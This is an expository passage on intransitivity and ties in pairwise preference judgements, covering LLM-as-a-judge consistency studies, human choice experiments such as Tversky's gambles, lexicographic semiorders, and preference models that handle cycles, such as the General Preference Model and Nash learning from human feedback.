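Developers often replace human raters with a language model, which can label every pair cheaply. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for two kinds of error in these labels. A circular error occurs when x ≻ y and y ≻ z but x does not beat z. An inequality error occurs when x ~ y and y ~ z but x and z do not tie. On three responses, the circular errors are the eight patterns that a semiorder forbids, and the inequality errors are the six that a semiorder allows but a weak order does not.

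Their main measure is the share of response sets that contain at least one error of either kind. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, this share was 7.23% for sets of four and 15.22% for sets of five. Random labels would give 90% and 99%. Wang and colleagues found that most of the errors came from ties and were of the inequality type, so more than half of what they count as inconsistency is compatible with a constant threshold.

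That majority does not show that the judge has a threshold, because random labels also produce more inequality errors than circular ones once ties make up more than about 39% of the labels. The baseline method also presents each pair in both orders and records a tie if the judge calls one or if the two verdicts differ, so some ties reflect a preference for the first or second position.

The proposed remedy adds the judge's probabilities for each outcome across the two orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. Suppose the judge gives x a 60% chance of being better, y 30% and a tie 10% in one order, and 45%, 50% and 5% in the other. The baseline records a tie because the verdicts differ. Under the new method, the totals are 1.05 for x, 0.80 for y and 0.15 for a tie, so x wins. For Llama 3.1 70B, this method cut the error rate on sets of five from 15.22% to 4.40%.

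Having fewer ties should account for much of a fall like this, since an inequality error requires two ties. The judge's agreement with the reference labels rose only from 80.42% to 81.61%. That measure counts every tie as wrong when the reference label has a winner, so even breaking ties at random would raise it. If the judge has a threshold, the method may recover the underlying ranking, or it may replace genuine ties with guesses.

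Wang and colleagues also let users set a tolerance, so that two responses count as tied if they differ by less than that amount. When the difference is in score, this rule defines a semiorder. A user could then be marked as making inequality errors for consistently applying a sensible tolerance.

### Distance from a weak order

The same difficulty affects a measure in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A judge compares six answers to each of 650 questions. It judges every pair in both orders and may call ties, which gives 30 judgements per question. The measure, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of those 30 judgements that would have to change to give a weak order. The researchers treat a higher score as a sign of more severe contradictions in the judge's reasoning.

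A perfect threshold judge can score well above zero. For P, Q, R, S and T, the labels become a weak order if R beats Q instead of tying with it, which changes one pair and so two judgements. A larger example has six answers with utilities 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 and a threshold of 1. Answers one or two places apart tie, and all other pairs have a winner. The nearest weak order puts the top three answers in one tied group and the bottom three in another. Three ties between the two groups have to become wins, which changes six judgements, so the judge scores 6.

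Turning these labels into a weak order takes at least three changes. With the answers numbered 1 to 6, the trios 1-2-4, 1-3-5 and 3-4-6 each show intransitive indifference, so at least one pair in each must change, and no pair belongs to more than one of these trios. If all six answers were within one threshold, they would all tie and the score would be 0. A threshold judge therefore looks worst when the answers are moderately far apart.

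Feng and colleagues tested judges on answers from six models of very different ability and on six answers from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges were about 200% more inconsistent on the single model's answers, which were more uniform. Noise would produce such an increase, and a threshold could too. Measuring the distance from a judge's labels to the nearest semiorder instead would help to distinguish the two causes, because a judge with a threshold but no noise would score 0 in both groups.

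### Closely matched models

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of closeness more directly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged answers from sets of three models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. They treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and classed all 14 patterns that are not weak orders as non-transitive. The table gives the share of instructions with a non-transitive pattern, with and without this tie band.

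| Trio of models A, B and C | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

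With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, non-transitivity generally rose as the models being compared came closer, and a wider analysis of trios drawn from 20 models showed the same trend. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rates were much higher and hardly varied. Its verdicts depended on the order of presentation for more than 96% of the instructions, so averaging across orders pushed many of its probabilities towards one half and into the tie band.

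Without the tie band, GPT-4-Turbo still produced 23 non-transitive cases in the closest trio, and thresholds cannot explain them. As the last section explained, a fixed bonus for the first answer acts like a threshold. But if only that bonus and the difference in quality mattered, the average over both orders would rise steadily with the difference, and there would be no cycles without the band. The 23 cases must come from random variation, a position bias that changes between pairs, or criteria that shift with the comparison.

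With the band, the count in that trio was 68, so at least 45 of the cases depended on treating near-even probabilities as ties. Some may be two ties and a win, which is consistent with a semiorder. Others may be a ≻ b ≻ c with a tie between a and c, which a semiorder forbids. The reported totals combine the two patterns.

In 67 of the 68 cases, at least one of the judge's three preferences reversed with the order of presentation. Non-transitivity affected 11% of the instructions with such a reversal and 0.5% of the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one. A fixed bonus could also produce this concentration, so the concentration alone does not favour noise. The cycles do favour noise. Non-transitivity caused by noise would also become more common as the models came closer, so the trend is not evidence of a threshold.

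Without the band, adding a tie option raised the number of non-transitive cases from 47 to 92 when GPT-4-Turbo reasoned before answering. A count based on weak orders makes such a rise likely, because 12 of the 14 patterns that weak orders forbid contain a tie. Both judges in this study are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

### Human choices with an "indifferent" button

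Psychologists have run the most thorough tests on people, mostly using gambles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered Tversky's 1969 experiment on intransitive choice and more than 20 other studies. They suppose that a person may have a different ranking in mind on each occasion. The rate of choosing a over b is then the total probability of the rankings that put a above b, so a person's choices can vary even if every ranking is transitive.

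Their early tests used forced choice. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, extended the approach to weak orders, using gambles like Tversky's. According to R Documentation's *regenwetter2012*, which describes the public data, participants could choose either gamble or "indifferent" and judged each pair 45 times. Each of the three sets had five gambles, and so ten pairs, which makes 450 answers per person for each set.

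If a person has some weak order in mind on every occasion, the answers must satisfy

P(a ≻ c) ≤ P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c)

because any weak order that puts a above c also puts a above b or b above c. A fixed threshold can violate this inequality as badly as possible. If a ~ b, b ~ c and a ≻ c on every occasion, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. With 45 repeats, a much milder violation would show.

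The participants' choices were consistent with variable weak orders. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober stress that this model is very restrictive, and they recommend explaining why preferences appear weakly ordered instead of developing further intransitive models. Since every weak order is a semiorder, the data also fit a mixture of semiorders. But the data can be explained without intransitive indifference, which is evidence against a large, stable threshold for these gambles.

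It is weaker evidence against a threshold that changes between trials. With the half-logistic thresholds described earlier, a rater detects a utility difference of 1 about 46% of the time and a difference of 2 about 76% of the time. If neighbouring items differ by 1, the inequality holds, since 76% is well below 46% plus 46%, or 92%.

*Ternary Paired Comparisons Induced by Semi- or Interval Order Preferences* (2011) takes up the corresponding problem for semiorders. One condition for such a test follows directly from the semiorder axiom. If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ w or w ≻ c, so any mixture of semiorders must satisfy

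P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c) − 1 ≤ P(a ≻ w) + P(w ≻ c)

The left side is the smallest possible rate at which both wins occur together. If a beats b 95% of the time and b beats c 95% of the time, both happen at least 90% of the time. Rates of 20% for a over w and 20% for w over c would then be too low for any mixture of semiorders. The condition also applies to pooled labels if each pair is judged by a random sample from the same pool of raters, because each rater may have a different semiorder. A developer could therefore test four responses without asking anyone to judge all six pairs, though passing would give little evidence about any individual rater.

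Choice rates can also hide intransitivity. Suppose a person has the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a in half the sessions and the reverse cycle in the other half. Every choice rate is then 50%, which a mixture of rankings fits perfectly. Birnbaum contrasts the mixture approach with a model in which a person has fixed preferences within a block of trials but makes random errors. This model uses the whole pattern of answers in each block, so it can detect such cycles.

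In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009) applied a model of this kind. They allowed each person's true preferences to be intransitive. They estimated a separate error rate for each choice from how often people changed their answer when the choice was repeated. Few people repeated an intransitive pattern, and the data were compatible with everyone's true preferences being transitive.

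Results for other kinds of item are similar. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, participants chose between every pair of five items 15 times. They did this separately for artworks, brands and gambles. Most people's choices fit a probabilistic model of transitive choice. So did the choices of everyone with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, although theirs were more variable.

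There is much less human evidence for chatbot answers. Feng and colleagues applied their measures to human evaluators and found an average distance from a weak order of 6.523 on complex tasks. This is close to the 6 that a perfect threshold judge could score, but it seems to have a different cause. The evaluators' verdicts on a pair differed between the two presentation orders 33.2% of the time, or for about five of the 15 pairs. Each disagreement adds at least one to the score, because no weak order can match both verdicts. Disagreements therefore account for at least 5.0 of the 6.5, leaving at most 1.5 of the 30 judgements for a stable threshold to explain.

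## When thresholds on several qualities make strict preference cyclic

A rater with a single threshold on a single scale cannot have cyclic strict preferences, but a rater who compares responses one quality at a time, with a threshold on one of the qualities, can. If a rater's strict preferences are cyclic, no reward model that gives each response a single number can represent them, even if the model includes a threshold.

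### Accuracy first, then clarity

A lexicographic semiorder is a rule for choosing between options with several qualities. The rater compares the options on the most important quality first. If they differ by more than a threshold, the rater picks the better one, and otherwise moves on to the next quality. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gives the example of an employer who cares far more about intelligence than about experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer picks the candidate with the higher score if the scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise the more experienced one.

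Now suppose that a rater scores three responses on two qualities, and decides on accuracy if the gap exceeds 1.5 and otherwise on clarity.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

A and B differ by only 1 in accuracy, so clarity decides and B wins. C beats B for the same reason. But A and C differ by 2 in accuracy, so A wins. The rater has the cycle A ≻ C, C ≻ B and B ≻ A without making any mistake. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(C) > u(B) > u(A).

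If the developer compares every pair equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward. It predicts 50% for every pair, although the rater always chooses the same response from a given pair. A Rao–Kupper threshold doesn't help, because there are no ties and the best fit sets α to zero. If the developer compares A with C twice as often as the other pairs, the rewards differ, but the model predicts that A beats B 60% of the time, when B always wins. Even a network that could measure accuracy and clarity perfectly would have this problem, because it must combine them into one number before comparing responses.

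A cycle can arise without a strict order of priority among the qualities. Tversky describes a more general rule, the additive difference model, in which a person turns the difference on each quality into an advantage for one side and adds up the advantages. Suppose an accuracy gap of 1 counts for half a point and a gap of 2 for three points, while each point of clarity counts as one point. B then leads A by half a point, C leads B by half a point, and A leads C by a full point. This is the same cycle as before, but the rater now uses both qualities in every comparison.

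Tversky proves that with three or more qualities, this rule guarantees transitivity only if every conversion is linear, so that doubling a gap doubles the advantage. The rater could then add up each response's qualities into one number and compare the numbers. With two qualities, the conversions may be curved, but they must have the same shape apart from a change of unit. If only accuracy has a threshold, neither condition holds.

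### Tversky's gambles and applicants

Tversky built five gambles, a to e, to test whether people could have such cycles. From a to e, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 and the expected value from $1.46 to $1.83. Each gamble had a card that showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to see. Someone with a threshold on probability would choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better odds when they were far apart.

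Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and the eight who tended to show this pattern went on to the main experiment. They made 20 forced choices for each pair of gambles over five weekly sessions. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky found the violation significant for five. One participant took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose gamble a over gamble e only 15% of the time.

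The predicted pattern was less common when the gambles were spaced further apart, as it should be if thresholds were responsible. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the criterion for the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when the steps in probability were twice as large.

A second experiment used hypothetical college applicants, with percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students, estimated each one's threshold on intellectual ability, and gave each student new applicants spaced according to that threshold. Of the resulting triples, 30.7% were intransitive, compared with an expected 19.9% under weak stochastic transitivity and 30.2% under a lexicographic semiorder.

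None of these students had noticed the intransitivity. One student, when shown the record, attributed it to a mistake, but called the rule reasonable when the experimenter explained it. Because both the people and the options were deliberately selected, the experiments show at most that cycles can occur, not how often.

### Cycles without a cyclic rater

Pooled labels can form a cycle even if every rater judges every pair and has transitive preferences. Suppose one rater ranks three responses x, y, z from best to worst, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two raters prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. This cycle requires no thresholds and arises because the raters have different utilities. A Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled labels again gives all three responses the same reward, whereas a separate reward model for each rater would recover that rater's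 ranking.

The same thing can happen within one person. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a dissertation advisor who always picks the nearest of three meeting places, but teaches in a different building on each of three days. On any given day the advisor's choices follow a ranking by distance, but over a term they form a cycle of two-thirds majorities. A violation of weak stochastic transitivity, which Tversky tested for, therefore does not prove that a preference is cyclic.

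Choice rates can sometimes distinguish the two. A ranking agrees with at most two of the three judgements x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x, so in a mixture of rankings the rates of these judgements add up to at most 2. The same limit holds for raters who have a threshold on a single utility scale and toss a coin when indifferent. The rates for the three raters above add up to exactly 2, but they would add up to 3 in a group who all followed the accuracy-first rule. For the participant who rarely chose gamble a over gamble e, the rates for a over c (70%), c over e (60%) and e over a (85%) add up to 2.15, but with 20 choices per pair, sampling error could easily explain the excess over 2.

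Tversky's statistical analysis also overstated the evidence for intransitive preferences. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis in 1985 with the correct distribution for the test, and only one violation of transitivity remained significant. Myung and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2005 with Bayesian methods, but the models they compared did not include a mixture of rankings. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, add that Tversky's analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order.

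Regenwetter and colleagues also looked at 107 datasets that pool choices across participants. The choice rates departed significantly from a mixture of rankings in only four of them, about as many as chance would produce. Pooling could hide a few people with real cycles, so pooled data are weaker evidence about individuals than repeated choices by the same person.

Birnbaum (2010) also tested the lexicographic rule itself, in three new tests with gambles, and found that few people's choices were compatible with any lexicographic semiorder. The dispute continues, however. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, point out that early replications supported Tversky. They fitted a simplified additive difference model to six replications of the lottery experiment. This model predicts transitive or intransitive choices depending on its parameters. Ranyard, Montgomery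 and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compare explanations in which a strength on one quality can make up for a weakness on another with explanations in which it cannot.

Stable preference cycles seem to be rare, at least when people choose between gambles. Chatbot responses differ in more ways than gambles do, and raters don't see a number for each quality, so cycles could be more or less common with chatbot responses.

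### Violations in language models' choices

Language models can repeat a comparison many times without tiring, which allows a more demanding test. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose between every pair of 50 items on four tasks. The models picked the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. They saw each pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, with the options labelled by random letters. They could not declare a tie.

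To measure violations of strong stochastic transitivity, the researchers sorted the items by average win rate and recorded, for each trio, how far the first item's win rate against the last fell short of the larger of the other two rates. They then simulated data from a model in which the win rate depends only on the gap between two items' average win rates and never falls as that gap grows. The observed shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases, and this held for each fixed wording and order.

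The excess varied widely. It was typically about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine dilemmas, but 0.02 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Some violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

One shared utility with varying thresholds cannot produce these results, because the better item's win rate never falls as the utility difference grows. Sorting the items by average win rate therefore sorts them by utility, and the outer pair in every trio has the largest utility difference, so the shortfall is zero apart from sampling error. This holds even if every threshold is 1. That case violates weak stochastic transitivity, but the violation comes from pairs with win rates of exactly 50%, which this measure does not count as a shortfall.

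Several other explanations remain possible. The accuracy-first rule fails the test, but so does a chooser with one utility who finds some pairs harder to compare than others, like the people who judged rectangles of different shapes. Chawla and colleagues instead propose a mixture of up to five rankings, with one drawn at random for each choice. With some probability the choice is then decided by a coin toss, and otherwise it follows Bradley–Terry with that ranking's rewards.

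They tested the mixture by fitting it to some pairs of items and predicting the choices on the rest. It usually predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. Predictions improved most on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations. The rankings can also reveal specific confusions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

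The mixture does not account for all the violations, though. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture reduced to a single ranking even though the test had found significant violations. One was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the excess was among the largest in the study. A single Bradley–Terry ranking with added coin tosses always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so the violations in these cases must have another cause. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a mixture from correlated noise, and they did not compare the mixture with a lexicographic semiorder.

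For comparison, they fitted the mixture to human votes from the Moral Machine experiment and found three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The main one favors children and pregnant women, while the next favors doctors and executives over them. These votes come from a crowd, so the rankings may belong to different people. They report no transitivity test for the human votes and no evidence that any individual rater has several rankings, a cycle or a threshold.

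### Comparing responses without a single score

A developer who finds real cycles can train a preference model that predicts the winner of a pair without giving each response a reward. The most direct design is a network that reads both responses together. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but it has to run once for each pair, so the number of runs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

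The General Preference Model avoids this problem by giving each response a low-dimensional vector. In the simplest version, the vectors are points on a circle, and the score for x against y is the sine of the angle from x to y. If A is at 0°, C at 120° and B at 240°, then A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each with a score of 0.87. Multiplying the scores by 10 before applying the logistic function raises each win probability above 99.9%.

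Without a reward to maximise, training also needs a different goal. Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two language models. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a model whose responses win at least as often as they lose against any other model's. For the three responses in the cycle, the equilibrium model produces each one a third of the time. A model that always produced A would lose every comparison with one that always produced B.

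Reward-based training does not lead there. Suppose the starting model produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The Bradley–Terry rewards are equal, so training leaves these proportions unchanged. A model that always answers B would beat the trained model 85% of the time, counting a comparison of B with itself as half a win.

Vectors alone have trouble with an ordinary ranking. Add a response D that is better than A, B and C on both qualities. To beat all three on the circle, D would need them all within the half-circle ahead of it, but A, B and C are spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions help in some cases but give no guarantee for every cycle. They therefore add a Bradley–Terry term:

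score of x against y = r(x) − r(y) + cyclic score of x against y

A high enough r(D) puts D above the others, regardless of the cycle among them. To test this, the researchers constructed cycles from UltraFeedback by comparing each pair of responses on a different quality, then added a response that beat the other three. The combined model learned these preferences faster and more accurately than a model using vectors alone. Because the cycles were artificial, the result shows that the model can represent such preferences, but not that modeling human labels requires this ability.

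On RewardBench 2, the gains were small. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma base model, the combined model averaged 57.6, compared with 55.9 for Bradley–Terry and 56.4 for the better of two vector models. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 71.0, compared with 70.1 for the best version of each alternative. Huang and colleagues also highlight the results on the Ties subset, but that subset has 102 prompts, so the lead over Bradley–Terry is two prompts for Gemma and one for Llama. The benchmark tests whether models can separate correct from incorrect answers and doesn't test for cycles, so these gains may have some other cause.

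They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards the equilibrium in three rounds. In each round the model wrote five responses to every prompt, and training favoured those the preference model expected to beat the others. The weight on the ranking part of the score fell from 2 in the first round to about 1.6 in the third, while the weight on the cyclic part rose from 0 to about 0.4. The table gives the results after the third round, with GPT models as judges.

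| Preference model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: Bradley–Terry | 40.1% | 40.9% | 8.08 |
| Gemma: combined, changing weights | 44.8% | 46.8% | 8.24 |
| Llama: Bradley–Terry | 40.6% | 43.7% | 7.99 |
| Llama: combined, changing weights | 41.9% | 44.7% | 7.86 |

The advantage was clear with the smaller preference model and slight or absent with the larger one. With constant weights and the larger preference model, the combined score reached 40.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, the same as Bradley–Terry. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the schedule rather than from representing cycles.

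The model produces three or five numbers per response instead of one, which adds little computation. But the design is more complicated, because it needs a component that adjusts the cyclic part to the prompt, limits on the size of both parts, and a schedule to tune. The separation between the parts is also imperfect. In theory it requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues accept that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

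### When a scalar reward is enough

Ties alone are no reason to use these methods. In a semiorder, the response with the highest utility never loses, so a model that always produces it is at a Nash equilibrium. If a ~ b, b ~ c and a ≻ c, always producing a is an equilibrium, but so is always producing b, because the rater never prefers anything to b. Seeking an equilibrium therefore does not use the evidence that a is better than b, whereas fitting a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair does.

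As long as strict preference is transitive, a developer can use a scalar reward to find a response that the rater never rejects in favour of another, even when no single threshold fits the labels. Suppose the developer compares all pairs equally often and counts each tie as half a win. If y beats x, then by transitivity y also beats everything that x beats, and everything that beats y also beats x. So y has the higher win count, and a response with the highest count can't lose to any other. The patterns 2+2 and 3+1 cause wrong predictions for some pairs, but they don't prevent the developer from finding such a response.

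When a cycle comes instead from pooling raters, an equilibrium gives the developer a compromise between them, while separate reward models would show each rater's preferences. Before choosing either, the developer can check whether the same person repeats the cycle.

If one person's choices are cyclic, the cause may lie partly in how the responses appear on the screen. Tversky suggests that people are more likely to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time, and to compare quality by quality when they see one quality at a time. A developer could collect separate labels for accuracy and clarity. The accuracy-first rater has a transitive preference on each quality, so a scalar reward can represent each one. The developer would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a gain in clarity, because the rater's cyclic choices imply no consistent rate of exchange.
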